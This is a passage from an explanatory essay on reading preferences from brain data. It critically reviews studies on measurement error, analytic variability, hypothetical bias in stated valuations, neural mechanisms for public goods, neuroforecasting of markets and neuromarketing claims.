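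The actual results were similar. In the original analysis, people chose the item with the stronger signal 56% of the time overall, but 83% of the time when the items were the furthest apart in the ranking. Webb and colleagues' model correctly classified 58–60% of the choices it was fitted to. The items' prices and Amazon star ratings predicted about 65% of choices, and adding the brain data raised this to about 70%. The brain data therefore seem to contain some information that prices and average ratings lack. The researchers didn't compare the brain data with the participants' own ratings.

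The items included lottery tickets with a 50% chance of winning between $10 and $30. People chose the larger prizes over the $10 one. Without a correction for measurement error, the model predicted that a larger prize would raise demand by only 2% based on activity in the MPFC and 5% based on activity in the striatum. The correction raised these figures to about 10% and 20%, which is still far too low for such an easy choice.

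The relationship between MPFC activity and choice was statistically clear in only six of the 12 people. Measurement error may also partly explain why Smith and colleagues' model failed for nearly half of their volunteers. If so, longer recordings would help for some of them, but not for anyone who spent the scan thinking about something else.

### Seventy teams and one gambling experiment

Results also depend on how researchers process the scans. They have to correct for head movement, decide how much to blur the images, choose a statistical model and set a threshold for counting a region as active. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people deciding about gambles with possible gains and losses. Each team tested the same nine hypotheses using its usual methods, and no two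 teams analysed the data in the same way.

Six of the hypotheses concerned brain regions whose activity researchers use to infer value. The table shows how many teams reported a significant result for each. The two groups of participants saw different ranges of gains and losses.

| Hypothesis | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| vmPFC activity rises with the size of the gain | 37% | 21% |
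| Ventral striatum activity rises with the size of the gain | 23% | 33% |
| vmPFC activity falls with the size of the loss | 84% | 33% |

The teams largely agreed about the effect of losses on the vmPFC in the first group. For the other five, between a fifth and almost two-fifths of the teams reported an effect. Researchers who bet on the outcome, including those who had analysed the data, expected far more teams to report effects than did.

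*The Failure of Blobology* points out that some of this disagreement comes from forcing a yes-or-no answer. Two teams can have nearly identical brain maps and fall on opposite sides of a threshold. The teams' maps agreed more than their conclusions did, and combining the maps supported four of the six hypotheses in the table, including the one that only 21% of teams had confirmed. But when Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues applied the same threshold and the same definition of each region to every team's map, the results still varied about as much.

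In the first group, seven of the 64 teams with usable maps had a pattern for gains that ran opposite to the main one, which is the most worrying result for someone trying to read value from brain activity. Four of the seven had used models that didn't properly separate the effect of a larger gain from the brain's general response to the task. A company that made this mistake with product scans could rank the products in reverse order, and its brain maps would look just as convincing. Each team's map averaged data from dozens of people, so the analysis of one person's noisier scan could be even more sensitive to such modeling choices.

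Decoders avoid part of the problem because they don't need a significance threshold and researchers can check them against real choices. A decoder that ranks products backwards will do worse than chance on new ones. But trying 70 ways of processing the scans and reporting only the most accurate result is as circular as using the test data to select voxels. Researchers should either choose the method in advance or report how much the predictions change under several reasonable methods. The same applies to EEG, where results can depend on the filters, the number of electrodes and the number of trials. *Successful reproduction of a large EEG study across software packages* describes the EEGManyPipelines project, which repeats the exercise by giving many teams the same EEG recordings.

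## Using brain data to correct what people say they would pay

A brain measure that is too noisy to reveal a preference by itself could still help correct other evidence, such as what people say they would pay. Researchers often have to rely on such statements because there are no purchases to study, as with a product that isn't on sale yet or a public good like a clean coastline.

### How much people exaggerate

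Suppose our volunteer would really pay up to $2 for the pretzels but says in a survey that she would pay $2.70. A company planning to charge $2.50 would wrongly count her as a customer. Economists use the term "hypothetical bias" for the systematic gap between what people say they would pay and what they would really pay.

Estimates of the size of this bias vary. List and Gallet (2001), in the meta-analysis *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?*, found that people overstated their valuations by a factor of about three on average. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, found a median ratio of stated to actual value of only 1.35, though a few ratios were very large. The volunteer's $2 would become $6 with the first figure and $2.70 with the second.

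The bias tends to be greater for public goods, such as national parks, than for things people buy in shops. *Altruism costs*, a brain-imaging paper, points out that public goods have no obvious market price to guide people's answers. If a million households each say they would pay $30 to protect a coastline, the estimated value of protecting it is $30 million. Dividing by 1.35 gives about $22 million, and dividing by three gives $10 million, so the choice of correction could decide whether protecting the coastline seems worth the cost.

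Some hypothetical answers are accurate enough to need no correction. *Congruence of BOLD Response across Intertemporal Choice Conditions* compared choices between earlier and later payments, using real and imaginary sums of $100. People discounted delayed money to a similar degree in both cases.

If everyone exaggerated what they would pay by the same proportion, a researcher could correct the answers by dividing them all by the same number. Brain data can improve on this correction only if the exaggeration varies between people or products, and brain activity varies with it.

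### Remedies that don't need a scanner

Smith and colleagues' paper on the snack experiment lists several ways economists have tried to fix the question itself. With a certainty scale, people say how sure they are of their answer, and the researcher can count only the confident buyers. In "cheap talk", the researcher urges people to answer as if the decision were real. Other researchers ask people to swear an oath to answer honestly. Another method lets people express support for a cause while admitting that they would pay little for it, so they don't have to name a large sum to show they care.

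Another approach is to correct the exaggerated answers afterwards. In statistical calibration, the researcher collects both hypothetical and real choices for some goods, estimates how the two are related, and uses that relationship to adjust hypothetical answers about other goods.

Smith and colleagues write that the limitations of these methods are widely acknowledged, and that economists mostly use them when they have no data on closely related choices. But the methods are cheap, and some of them help. Reminding people of what else they could do with their money, for example, can bring their answers closer to real values. To justify the cost of a scan, a neural correction therefore has to be more accurate than a survey answer that has already had an ordinary correction, not just more accurate than the raw answer.

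### Real and hypothetical choices in the scanner

Kang, Rangel and colleagues (2011), in *Hypothetical and Real Choice Differentially Activate Common Valuation Areas*, scanned people while they made real and hypothetical choices about buying consumer goods. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex and the ventral striatum correlated with the value of the goods in both conditions, but more strongly when the choices were real. The researchers concluded that people use the same valuation system for both kinds of choice. They also ruled out the explanation that hypothetical bias occurs because imaginary purchases produce a stronger value signal.

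Kang and Camerer (2013), in *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap*, studied things that people would pay to avoid. They showed 27 people pictures of 50 mostly unpleasant foods, including pigs' feet, canned oysters and a large dollop of wasabi. People bid between $0 and $4 for the right not to eat each one, using the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure. They first bid hypothetically on all 50 foods, then bid on them again for real. At the end, the computer drew one real trial, and anyone who had bid too little had to eat two or three spoonfuls of that food. (The researchers excluded one further person who became too nauseous to finish the scan.)

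Real bids averaged $1.92 and hypothetical bids $1.63, so people understated what they would pay by about 15%, whereas they usually overstate it. Kang and Camerer suggest that people in a calm state underestimate how much disgust will affect them, which psychologists call a hot-cold empathy gap. A popular theory that hypothetical bias arises because people don't take spending imaginary money seriously doesn't explain this result, since it implies that the hypothetical bids would be too high here as well. People may also underestimate the pain of paying, but the error about disgust seems to have been larger in this experiment.

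Activity in part of the vmPFC and in the amygdala, which responds to threats among other things, fell as real bids rose but showed no such relationship with hypothetical bids. The vmPFC result makes sense, because people bid more to avoid worse foods, so a value signal should fall as bids rise. The amygdala result is odder, because the region was more active for less disgusting foods when the choice was real. The researchers speculate that people who bid low knew they might have to eat the food, while people who bid high expected to escape it. They call this a reverse inference, and suggest testing it by telling people immediately after each bid whether they will have to eat the food.

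The real bids always came second, so repetition may explain part of the difference. Kang and Camerer chose this order because they feared that real bids would change how people approached the hypothetical ones. They argue that repetition should have weakened the brain's response to value, but they found a stronger response. The earlier work with consumer goods found behavioural differences whichever type of bid came first. This is reassuring, but reversing the order for half of the volunteers would have been a better test.

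Brain activity in moral choices also depends on whether the stakes are real. In *Differential neural circuitry and self-interest in real vs hypothetical moral decisions*, people chose between earning money and sparing someone an electric shock. Real and hypothetical choices both activated a network associated with empathy, but real choices also activated the amygdala and the anterior cingulate.

These results suggest two ways to use brain data. Where the value signals overlap, a decoder trained on real choices might also work on scans of people who have nothing at stake. Where activity differs, the difference might help measure the bias. For example, if someone's amygdala responds to a hypothetical question much as it does to a real choice, her answer may need less correction. To test this, researchers would have to check whether brain activity during the hypothetical question predicts the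 gap between a person's hypothetical and real bids for the same item. Kang and Camerer compared the two conditions but didn't try to predict the gap.

The bids themselves indicate how much a scan could add. Across the 50 foods, average hypothetical and real bids had a correlation of 0.91, and the researchers summarised the relationship as:

real bid = 0.96 × hypothetical bid + $0.35

This turns the average hypothetical bid of $1.63 into $1.91, almost exactly the real average. A correlation of 0.91 means hypothetical bids account for about 83% of the variation between foods, so brain data could explain at most the remaining 17%, and some of that is noise. There is more room for improvement in comparing people, because the correlation between each person's average hypothetical and real bids was 0.74, which leaves about 45% of the variation unexplained.

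Kang and Camerer also propose influencing the hypothetical answer as people give it, instead of correcting it afterward. Mild shocks or frightening faces might put people into something like the state they're in when making a real choice. A simpler idea is to let them see and smell the actual food, which wouldn't require a scanner.

### Learning from responses that aren't choices

Smith and colleagues propose a more general method, which they call non-choice revealed preference. A researcher measures people's responses to some goods when they aren't making real choices, then observes their real choices among those goods and estimates how the two are related. The researcher then measures the same kinds of responses to a good that has no choice data and uses the relationship to predict what people would choose. The responses can be hypothetical choices, ratings, brain activity, pupil size or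 any combination of these. Statistical calibration of survey answers is a special case that uses only one kind of response.

A simple version for willingness to pay is:

real value = a + b × stated value + c × brain response + error

Suppose a researcher fits this equation to the volunteer's bids for 50 snacks and finds that a is $0.20, b is 0.5 and c is $0.30, with the brain response measured in standard deviations from its average. The volunteer then says she would pay $3 for a new snack. If her brain response to it is average, the predicted real value is $0.20 + 0.5 × $3, or $1.70. If her response is one standard deviation above average, the prediction rises by $0.30 to $2.

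The researcher can test whether the scan improves predictions by fitting the equation again without the brain response and comparing the two versions on snacks not used in the fitting. An unreliable brain measure will have a small coefficient c, because most of its variation is unrelated to value.

The method assumes that a, b and c are the same for the new good as for the old ones. Kang and Camerer's experiment shows how this assumption can fail. If a researcher had learned from ordinary consumer goods to divide stated values by 1.35, and had done the same for the unpleasant foods, the average stated bid of $1.63 would have become $1.21. The average real bid was $1.92, so the correction would have more than doubled the error.

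Smith and colleagues say they have repeatedly heard the objection that nobody can verify this assumption where the method is most needed. Economists need the method for the coastline because people can't make real choices about it, so there are no choices to check the prediction against. The researchers reply that economists often predict outcomes they can't observe, such as the effects of a policy, even when they work from ordinary choice data. They think people can reasonably trust predictions that can't be checked if the relationship behind them holds across a wide range of goods, including some related to the one in question, and many other predictions from it prove correct.

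This fairly answers the claim that the method is illegitimate in principle. How much the method helps in practice depends on how similar the new good is to those already tested. A relationship that holds for 100 snacks is decent evidence about how people value another snack, but weak evidence about how they value a coastline.

The one direct study of environmental goods had discouraging results. *The Measurement of Subjective Value and Its Relation to Contingent Valuation* (Khaw, Grab and colleagues, 2015) examined whether activity in the vmPFC and ventral striatum follows the value of environmental proposals, as it does for other goods. The values people gave in a contingent valuation survey, the standard survey method for pricing such proposals, didn't correlate with activity in these regions, either for individuals or for the group. In some participants, they did correlate with activity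 in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, which researchers associate with cognitive control and changes of strategy.

One explanation is that the survey answers didn't measure value, perhaps because people were working out what a reasonable person would say. Another is that the usual brain regions don't carry a value signal for this kind of good. Real choices could show which is right, but researchers don't have data on them. In either case, a researcher can't safely assume that an equation fitted to snacks will correct an answer about a national park.

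### Whether the scan adds anything

Non-choice revealed preference doesn't require brain data. *Non-Choice Evaluations Predict Behavioral Responses to Changes in Economic Conditions* (Bernheim, Björkegren and colleagues, 2013) used people's subjective evaluations of products instead. The researchers estimated how these evaluations related to how often people chose each product, then used that relationship to predict how demand would respond to price. In their laboratory experiment, this gave accurate estimates where standard methods either couldn't be used or were very inaccurate. Two of the researchers, Bernheim and Rangel, had also worked on the snack experiment.

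Smith and colleagues think biological measures might still add something, because automatic processes that people aren't aware of can affect their choices. Their experiment didn't test this, however.

The closest tests so far have found small gains. In the shopping experiment by Knutson and colleagues, the model that predicts purchases from ratings is already a form of statistical calibration, because its weights are fitted to real choices. Adding brain activity barely improved the fit. But people gave those ratings after their real choices, so the ratings probably contained less hypothetical bias than survey answers would. Hakim and colleagues found a larger gain when they added EEG to a questionnaire, but the questionnaire didn't ask for a price. A direct test, which neither experiment ran, would collect stated prices first and real bids afterwards, then compare the best ordinary correction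 with and without brain data.

### Making honesty pay

Brain data might also improve stated valuations by giving people a reason to tell the truth. Suppose the residents of an apartment building are deciding whether to hire a security guard. The guard would protect everyone, including residents who don't pay, so the protection is a public good. If each resident's share of the cost depends on how much they say they value the guard, residents have a reason to understate that value. Economists call this the free-rider problem.

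Ideally, the residents would hire the guard exactly when the total benefit exceeds the cost, and their payments would add up to that cost. Reporting honestly would be each resident's best choice whatever the others did, and everyone could expect to gain from taking part. Economists have proved that no set of rules can guarantee all of this using only what people report. Krajbich, Camerer and colleagues (2009) showed in *Using Neural Measures of Economic Value* that the proof no longer applies if the rules can also use an independent signal, even a poor one, of what the guard is worth to each person.

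In each of 50 trials, the experimenters assigned each volunteer a high value ($8 to $10) or a low value ($0 to $2) for an imaginary public good. Volunteers belonged to groups of 5 to 25, and the good cost $5 per member. Each volunteer saw their value in the scanner and later reported whether it was high or low. The group got the good if the reported values added up to more than the cost. Afterwards, a decoder predicted from each volunteer's brain activity whether they had seen a high or low value.

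The volunteer's tax depended on both the volunteer's report and the decoder's guess. In the table below, the first two columns of figures give the basic tax, and the last two give the average tax if the decoder is right 60% of the time. A negative tax is a payment to the volunteer. The figures are based on Krajbich's doctoral thesis (2011).

| Report | Decoder guesses high | Decoder guesses low | Average tax if the true value is high | Average tax if the true value is low |
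|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | $1 | $16 | $7 | $10 |
| Low | $30 | −$20 | $10 | $0 |

If our volunteer has a high value and says so, the decoder will probably agree and she will pay $1, but 40% of the time it will disagree and she will pay $16:

0.6 × $1 + 0.4 × $16 = $7

If she claims to have a low value, she has a 60% chance of paying $30 and a 40% chance of receiving $20:

0.6 × $30 − 0.4 × $20 = $10

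Lying therefore costs her $3 on average. If the decoder were no more accurate than chance, honesty would cost her $8.50 and lying $5, so she would do better to lie. Honesty becomes the better choice for her once the decoder is about 55% accurate. For someone with a low value, honesty is better even if the decoder performs at chance.

The group then shares any shortfall or surplus equally. For example, in a group of five, three people might value the good at about $9 and two at about $1. The good costs $25, and the group's basic taxes total $21 on average, so each person pays another 80 cents. Someone with a high value pays $7.80 in all and gains $1.20, while someone with a low value pays 80 cents and gains 20 cents.

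The decoder had been right 60% of the time in an earlier experiment with 14 people, and the researchers told the new volunteers so. With these ten volunteers, it was right 56% of the time, with a standard error of 4 percentage points. Yet the volunteers reported high values honestly 99.5% of the time and low values 96.5% of the time. The groups achieved 93% of the greatest possible benefit, compared with 23% for the best set of rules that doesn't use brain data.

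The near-perfect honesty depended on what people believed about the decoder. They got no feedback during the experiment and, when asked afterwards, guessed that the decoder had been right 64% of the time. To make sure people understood the rules, the researchers had also explained that honesty paid best and shown them the calculations, so the experiment doesn't show that people would work this out for themselves. The 23% figure used for comparison was calculated from theory rather than measured in a second group of people.

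If the decoder's true accuracy was 56%, the rules no longer benefited everyone. In the group of five, an honest person with a low value would pay $1.64 on average for something worth about $1 to her. Her tax would also vary widely, because she would receive about $20 if the decoder agreed with her and pay about $30 if it didn't. The experimenters paid people according to their average result over 50 trials, which removed most of this variation. Residents deciding once about a security guard would have no other trials to average over, and many would probably refuse to take part. Krajbich and colleagues acknowledge that aversion to risk and loss makes voluntary participation harder, and expect more accurate decoders to reduce the problem.

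The rules would work with any informative signal, so a cheaper one, such as pupil size, might work. People might try to fool the measurement, and the researchers told the volunteers they were free to try to control their brain activity. But an honest person pays less on average when the decoder is more accurate, so she has a reason to cooperate.

A harder problem is that the experimenters assigned the values. The decoder only had to detect whether someone had just seen a large or a small number that determined her pay, and researchers could train it on trials where they knew the answer. According to Caltech, Rangel has imagined scanning a random sample of the people who would benefit from a new highway instead of holding a vote. To train a decoder for that, researchers would need to know what the highway is worth to some of those people, which is what they are trying to find out. They could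 train it on snacks or consumer goods instead, but they would have to assume that brain activity is related to value in the same way for highways. Nobody could check that assumption without real choices about highways.

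## Predicting markets from small groups of brains

Rangel's idea about the highway was to scan a few people to learn what a whole population values, and companies want to do something similar with products. In neuroforecasting, researchers use the average brain response of a small group, often about 30 people, to predict how a much larger population will behave.

This is a different task from reading one person's preference, and in some ways an easier one. A person's measured response to a product combines how much people in general like it, how her own taste differs from theirs, and measurement error. Suppose that across products these three parts have variances of 1, 4 and 20. One person's response then has a correlation of only 0.2 with what people in general like. Averaging 30 people divides the variance from personal taste and error by 30:

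correlation with general liking = √(1 / (1 + 24/30)) ≈ 0.75

The same average correlates at only 0.33 with what a new person wants, because averaging removes personal taste along with the noise. Scanning thousands more people would raise the correlation only to 0.45.

### Songs, smokers and advertisements

Berns and Moore (2011), in *A neural predictor of cultural popularity*, used scans from an earlier study of how popularity ratings influence teenagers. The teenagers had listened to 15-second clips of songs by little-known artists, and the researchers later looked up the songs' sales over about three years. They had usable scans from 27 people and sales figures for 87 of the 120 songs. Accumbens activity correlated with the logarithm of sales at 0.32, or 0.27 without one outlying song. The teenagers' ratings of how much they liked the songs correlated with it at only 0.11.

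A correlation of 0.32 explains about 10% of the variation in log sales. When Berns and Moore counted a song as a hit if it sold at least 15,000 copies, a model using brain activity correctly identified 80% of the non-hits but only 30% of the hits. It therefore predicted a hit for 30% of the hits and 20% of the non-hits, which gives a Bayes factor of 1.5. If one song in ten is a hit, the prediction raises a song's chance from 10% to about 14%. Discover's *What Makes a Song Commercially Successful?* points out that the sales figures included albums and compilations, and quotes Rangel as saying he wouldn't invest in a company on this basis.

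Falk, Berkman and Lieberman (2012), in *From Neural Responses to Population Behavior*, scanned smokers as they watched three television campaigns for a quit-smoking phone line. According to the University of Oregon's *A few individual brains may predict the behaviors of larger populations*, all 31 were heavy smokers who wanted to quit. The researchers compared calls to the line in the months before and after each campaign. The Association for Psychological Science's *Small “Neural Focus Groups” Predict Anti-Smoking Ad Campaign Success* gives increases of 2.8 to 32 times. Average activity in part of the MPFC correctly ranked the campaigns by increase in calls, but the smokers' own judgments did not.

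Three campaigns can be ordered in only six ways, so a random guess is right one time in six. A researcher who could choose among five unrelated brain regions would have about a 60% chance of finding at least one that gave the right order by luck. Falk and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing their region in advance. Activity in the other regions they checked, including the ventral striatum, did not match the order. But each television market saw only one campaign, so differences between the markets could also have affected the number of calls.

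*Functional brain imaging predicts public health campaign success* later used responses to 400,000 emails containing anti-smoking images. Brain activity and ratings together explained up to 65% of the variation in the response. The brain data helped predict the response to images that made strong negative arguments against smoking, but not to similar neutral ones. The large number of emails makes the estimate of each image's success rate more precise, but it doesn't increase the number of images.

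In *Predicting Advertising Success Beyond Traditional Measures*, Venkatraman and colleagues (2015) used 37 television advertisements to compare methods including fMRI, EEG, eye tracking and bodily measures such as heart rate. They tested how well each method predicted advertising elasticity, the percentage by which sales change when advertising rises by 1%. fMRI explained the most variation beyond traditional measures such as questionnaires, and activity in the ventral striatum was the strongest predictor. MIT Technology Review's *Business Impact* reports that an advertising industry body paid for the project, and calls the results not definitive. With many measures and only 37 advertisements, some measures will probably look useful by chance, so the ranking needs to be tested on new advertisements.

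### Thirty-six crowdfunding projects

In *When Brain Beats Behavior*, Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017) tested whether the same brain scans could forecast both individual and market choices. Thirty people decided, while being scanned, whether to give money to each of 36 documentary films on the crowdfunding website Kickstarter. The researchers carried out one decision, drawn at random, with real money. They collected the scans before anyone knew which films would reach their funding targets. They then repeated the study with 32 people and 36 other films.

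| Data used | Volunteers' own choices | Kickstarter outcomes | Kickstarter outcomes, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 86.4% | 52.9% | 55.8% |
| Selected brain regions | 57.8% | 59.1% | 61.1% |
| Whole brain | 58.7% | 67% | – |

"Behaviour" means the volunteers' ratings of the projects when predicting their own choices, and also includes the choices they made in the first study when predicting Kickstarter outcomes. Ratings predicted an individual's choices far better than brain activity did, but brain activity was better at forecasting which projects would succeed. Activity in both the accumbens and the MPFC predicted what volunteers chose, but only accumbens activity was related to success on Kickstarter, and that relationship was statistically significant in both studies.

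The forecasts are weaker than the table suggests. In the second study, 22 of the 36 projects failed, so always predicting failure would also have been right 61.1% of the time. The paper describes balancing successes and failures for the volunteers' own choices, but not for the Kickstarter outcomes. In the first study, half the projects succeeded, so the baseline is 50%, but random guessing would still get at least 21 of 36 (58%) right about one time in five. The p-value of 0.008 for the 59.1% accuracy presumably comes from counting each volunteer's viewing of a project as a separate case.

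The whole-brain result is harder to attribute to luck, since guessing would get 24 or more projects right only about 3% of the time, and the researchers tested it on whole projects they had held out. But there was a simpler way to forecast the same outcomes. Ten of the 12 projects with a picture of a face succeeded, compared with two of the 12 that showed a place and six of the 12 that showed text. Predicting success for faces and failure for places, and tossing a coin for text, would be right 72% of the time on average. Someone would have to learn this rule from other projects first, but a classifier also has to be trained on other projects, and it is easy to tell from brain activity whether a person is looking at a face.

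Genevsky and colleagues report that the accumbens result held after they controlled for the type of picture. But for each region, they used the moments when activity differed significantly between successful and unsuccessful projects, or all moments if no such difference appeared. Selecting data this way is the circularity Kriegeskorte and colleagues warned about.

### Does an early feeling generalise better than a choice?

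It is odd that brain activity could forecast a market when the choices it leads to can't. In *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025) propose that people first react emotionally, then combine this reaction with their own goals and circumstances. Nearly everyone might be drawn to chocolate, but one person then remembers her diet and another his budget. On this account, accumbens activity reflects the early reaction, which people largely share. MPFC activity and the final choice also reflect personal considerations, so they are poorer guides to what other people will do.

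To test this, the researchers reused scans of 32 people from the second crowdfunding study and 33 people from a study of 32 YouTube videos. They then recruited 2,956 new online participants for the films and 992 for the videos, and measured how popular each item was with them. They sorted these participants into quarters by how closely they resembled the scanned volunteers in age, education, employment and similar characteristics. If choices depend on personal circumstances, the volunteers' choices should forecast those of similar people best.

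The table shows how strongly each measure was related to an item's popularity online. The figures are standardised coefficients, and asterisks mark the statistically significant ones.

| Experiment | Measure from the scanned volunteers | All online participants | Most similar quarter | Least similar quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdfunding | Choices | 0.32 | 0.44* | 0.28 |
| Crowdfunding | Accumbens activity | 0.66* | 0.61* | 0.64* |
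| Videos | Choices | −0.07 | 0.07 | −0.19 |
| Videos | Accumbens activity | 0.51* | 0.47* | 0.51* |

Accumbens activity was related to popularity about equally in all the groups. Choices became less closely related to popularity as the online participants became less similar to the volunteers (p = 0.012 across the two experiments), while accumbens activity showed no such trend (p = 0.56). This counts against a simpler explanation, described in *Integrating media content analysis, reception analysis, and media effects studies*, that neuroforecasting works because the people scanned are representative of the audience.

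The evidence that volunteers' choices forecast better when the volunteers resemble the market comes mainly from the crowdfunding experiment. In the video experiment, their choices failed to forecast popularity even among the people most like them, so a lack of similarity can't be the main reason for the failure. The main reason could be that volunteers and online participants did different tasks. In the crowdfunding experiment, volunteers decided whether to spend real money, whereas online participants said which of two films they preferred. In the video experiment, volunteers could skip a video at any time after the first few seconds, but online participants watched 15 seconds and then said whether they wanted to continue.

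Genevsky and colleagues also resampled their data. In about 97% of the resamples, the coefficient for choices fell by more than the median fall in the coefficient for accumbens activity. Using the median leaves out the uncertainty in the accumbens result.

The claim that people share the early reaction rests partly on how consistently the volunteers responded to the same items. The intraclass correlations were 0.44 and 0.41 for the accumbens in the two experiments, and 0.27 and 0.20 for the MPFC. Judging by the published test statistics, these figures measure the consistency of the whole group's average response. By our calculation, they imply that only about 2% of the variation in one person's accumbens responses was shared with other people. Averaging makes this small shared part usable, but the group figures don't show that two people's accumbens responses to the films were much alike.

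The lower figures for the MPFC could reflect more personal responses, as the theory holds, or just more measurement error. Showing the same people each item several times would help separate the two. The accumbens may also respond to something other than feeling, such as a striking picture, and calling its activity "affective" is itself a reverse inference. In the 2017 study, the volunteers' ratings of how positively excited they felt didn't forecast success on Kickstarter, but they gave these ratings after the scan, so they may not have captured their first reactions.

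The smoking study also poses a problem for the theory, because activity in the MPFC matched the outcome and activity in the ventral striatum didn't. Genevsky and colleagues suggest that different markets may depend on different parts of the decision, and that the MPFC may matter more in markets where social considerations matter more. This may be true, but it could explain almost any result unless researchers say beforehand which region should forecast which market.

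The online participants also represented the real markets poorly. Their preferences had a correlation of only 0.12 with the original outcomes on Kickstarter and 0.24 with those on YouTube. The models forecast the preferences of new people, but the researchers fitted them to all the films or videos at once, so the results don't show how well the models would forecast preferences for a new film or video.

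### Fourteen pitches

EEG would make such forecasts much cheaper. In *Predicting entrepreneur fundraising success from focus group EEG data*, Yun, Heaton and colleagues (2026) recorded 28 people watching 14 pitches from *Shark Tank*, a television programme in which entrepreneurs ask investors for money. Frontal asymmetry had a correlation of 0.66 (p = 0.010) with the amount each pitch raised, compared with 0.46 (p = 0.099) for the viewers' own predictions of whether the pitch would get a deal.

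The number of pitches limits the precision of both figures. An approximate 95% interval for a correlation r comes from transforming it to a scale on which its standard error depends only on the number of items n:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with standard error 1/√(n − 3)

The researcher adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors and converts the results back. With 14 pitches, the standard error is 0.30, regardless of how many people wear electrodes. We calculated the intervals below.

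| Measure and outcome | People | Items | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal asymmetry and money raised | 28 | 14 pitches | 0.66 | 0.20 to 0.88 |
| Viewers' predictions and money raised | 28 | 14 pitches | 0.46 | −0.09 to 0.80 |
| Accumbens activity and song sales | 27 | 87 songs | 0.32 | 0.12 to 0.50 |
| Liking and song sales | 27 | 87 songs | 0.11 | −0.10 to 0.31 |

The true correlation for frontal asymmetry could be anywhere from modest to very high. The interval for the viewers' predictions overlaps with most of that range, so the data don't show that EEG forecasts better than asking people. The same problem affects the comparison between accumbens activity and liking for songs. Even when one correlation is significant and another isn't, the difference between them may not be significant.

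Yun and colleagues also tested many relationships, measuring asymmetry in 59 overlapping five-second windows and the similarity of viewers' brain activity from moment to moment. Asymmetry early in a pitch was related to the interest of 497 people online, but asymmetry was not related to whether the pitch got a deal in any window. Similarity between viewers at around 47 to 50 seconds was related to getting a deal, but similarity was never related to online interest. With 59 windows and a 5% threshold, about three windows would be significant by chance on average, and they would often be adjacent because the windows overlap. The researchers estimate that they had only a 38% chance of detecting even a large effect of similarity, and they call their design exploratory.

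Small samples of items also make publication bias worse. With 14 items, a correlation has to exceed 0.53 to be significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation is 0.3 and journals publish only significant results, every published estimate in the right direction will exceed 0.53. Readers can't tell how many researchers have compared old scans with sales figures, found no significant correlation and published nothing.

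Preregistration would help with both problems. Researchers would publish their choice of brain region, time window and model, and a forecast for each product, before the outcomes are known. None of the papers on songs, crowdfunding and pitches mentions preregistration. The *Shark Tank* pitches had already aired, so their outcomes were public. The 2017 crowdfunding scans came before the outcomes, but the researchers could still choose the time points afterwards. In a convincing test, researchers would register forecasts for perhaps a hundred new products and compare them with forecasts from ratings and from simple product features, such as whether the picture shows a face.

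### One forecast for everyone

Even an accurate market forecast would not show that researchers can read an individual's preference. Dmochowski, Bezdek and colleagues (2014), in *Audience preferences are predicted by temporal reliability of neural processing*, recorded EEG from people watching television programmes and measured how similar their brain responses were. This similarity predicted the ratings of the large broadcast audience more accurately than the participants' own ratings.

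A group average gives each product a single score, whether a particular person loves or hates it. To find out what our volunteer prefers, a researcher would need to know how her response differs from everyone else's, and the forecast averages those differences out.

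## Judging what neuromarketing companies claim

Neuromarketing companies record how people respond to advertisements, packages and products, then turn the recordings into scores with names such as "engagement" or "memory". *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* lists Google, Disney, CBS and Frito-Lay among the businesses that have bought such research. The buyer usually sees only the score and the seller's interpretation of it.

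### What is for sale

According to *Situation of Neuromarketing Consulting in Spain*, Spanish consultancies mostly used EEG with mobile eye trackers, and none used fMRI. Their EEG headsets had dry sensors, which are more practical than the wet sensors common in medicine but less reliable.

Neuromarketing studies use small samples, usually fewer than 100 people and sometimes only 20, according to *Uncovering Emotion* (Stipp and Woodard, 2011), a report for the Advertising Research Foundation (ARF), an American industry body. Some methods also exclude left-handed people, pregnant women or people with tattoos.

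Around 2010, universities charged about $500 an hour for an fMRI scanner, but staff and overheads made up at least three-quarters of a project's cost. At those rates, scanning 30 people for an hour each would cost $15,000 in scanner time and at least $60,000 in total.

Eight companies described their products for the ARF report. The quotations in the table are their own advertising claims from 2011.

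| Company | What it recorded | What it claimed to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup & Robinson | Electrical activity in facial muscles | "noncognitive, instantaneous, emotional response" |
| Innerscope | Sweating, heartbeat, breathing and movement, from a belt | Emotional engagement |
| Mindlab | EEG, eye movements and sweating | Attention and emotion |
| MSW/LAB | EEG, sweating, eye movements and reaction times, among others | Whether viewers were "energized and excited by an ad and eventually driven to action" |
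| NeuroCompass | fMRI | Emotion, used to "predict both preference and willingness to purchase" |
| Neuro-Insight | A variant of EEG in which viewers wear flickering glasses | Memory, engagement and "whether the material attracts or repels the viewer" |
| Sands Research | EEG and eye movements | A "Neuro-Engagement Score" |
| Sensory Logic | Facial expressions, coded from video | Seven emotions, each movement scored for impact and appeal |

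Two companies can use the word "engagement" for different things. Innerscope defined it as attention that triggers an emotional response, and calculated it from how strongly and how similarly viewers' bodies reacted. Neuro-Insight defined it as a sense of personal relevance, and measured it from brain activity recorded at the scalp. A commercial that startles everyone could score high on the first measure and low on the second.

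Some newer products don't record anyone's responses to the advertisement being tested. *From metric to model* (Ramsøy, 2026) describes systems that are trained on earlier recordings and meant to predict attention, emotion and memory from the advertisement alone.

### Four claims that went too far

Some popular accounts have described a "buy button" in the brain, drawing on experiments in which certain regions were more active before people bought something. But activity that precedes a purchase doesn't necessarily cause it, and Knutson and colleagues needed three regions to predict purchases with 60% accuracy. To establish that a buy button exists, researchers would have to change activity in one region and show that people then bought things they would otherwise have refused. Stipp and Woodard found no support for the fear that neuromarketers can manipulate people's desires against their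 will, and they blamed that fear partly on the industry's exaggerations.

In the experiment that made neuromarketing famous, McClure and colleagues (2004) gave people Coke and Pepsi in a scanner. According to Cao and Reimann, when people didn't know which brand they were drinking, activity in the vmPFC correlated with their preferences. Knowing that a drink was Coke strongly affected their preferences, and activity also appeared in the hippocampus, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the midbrain.

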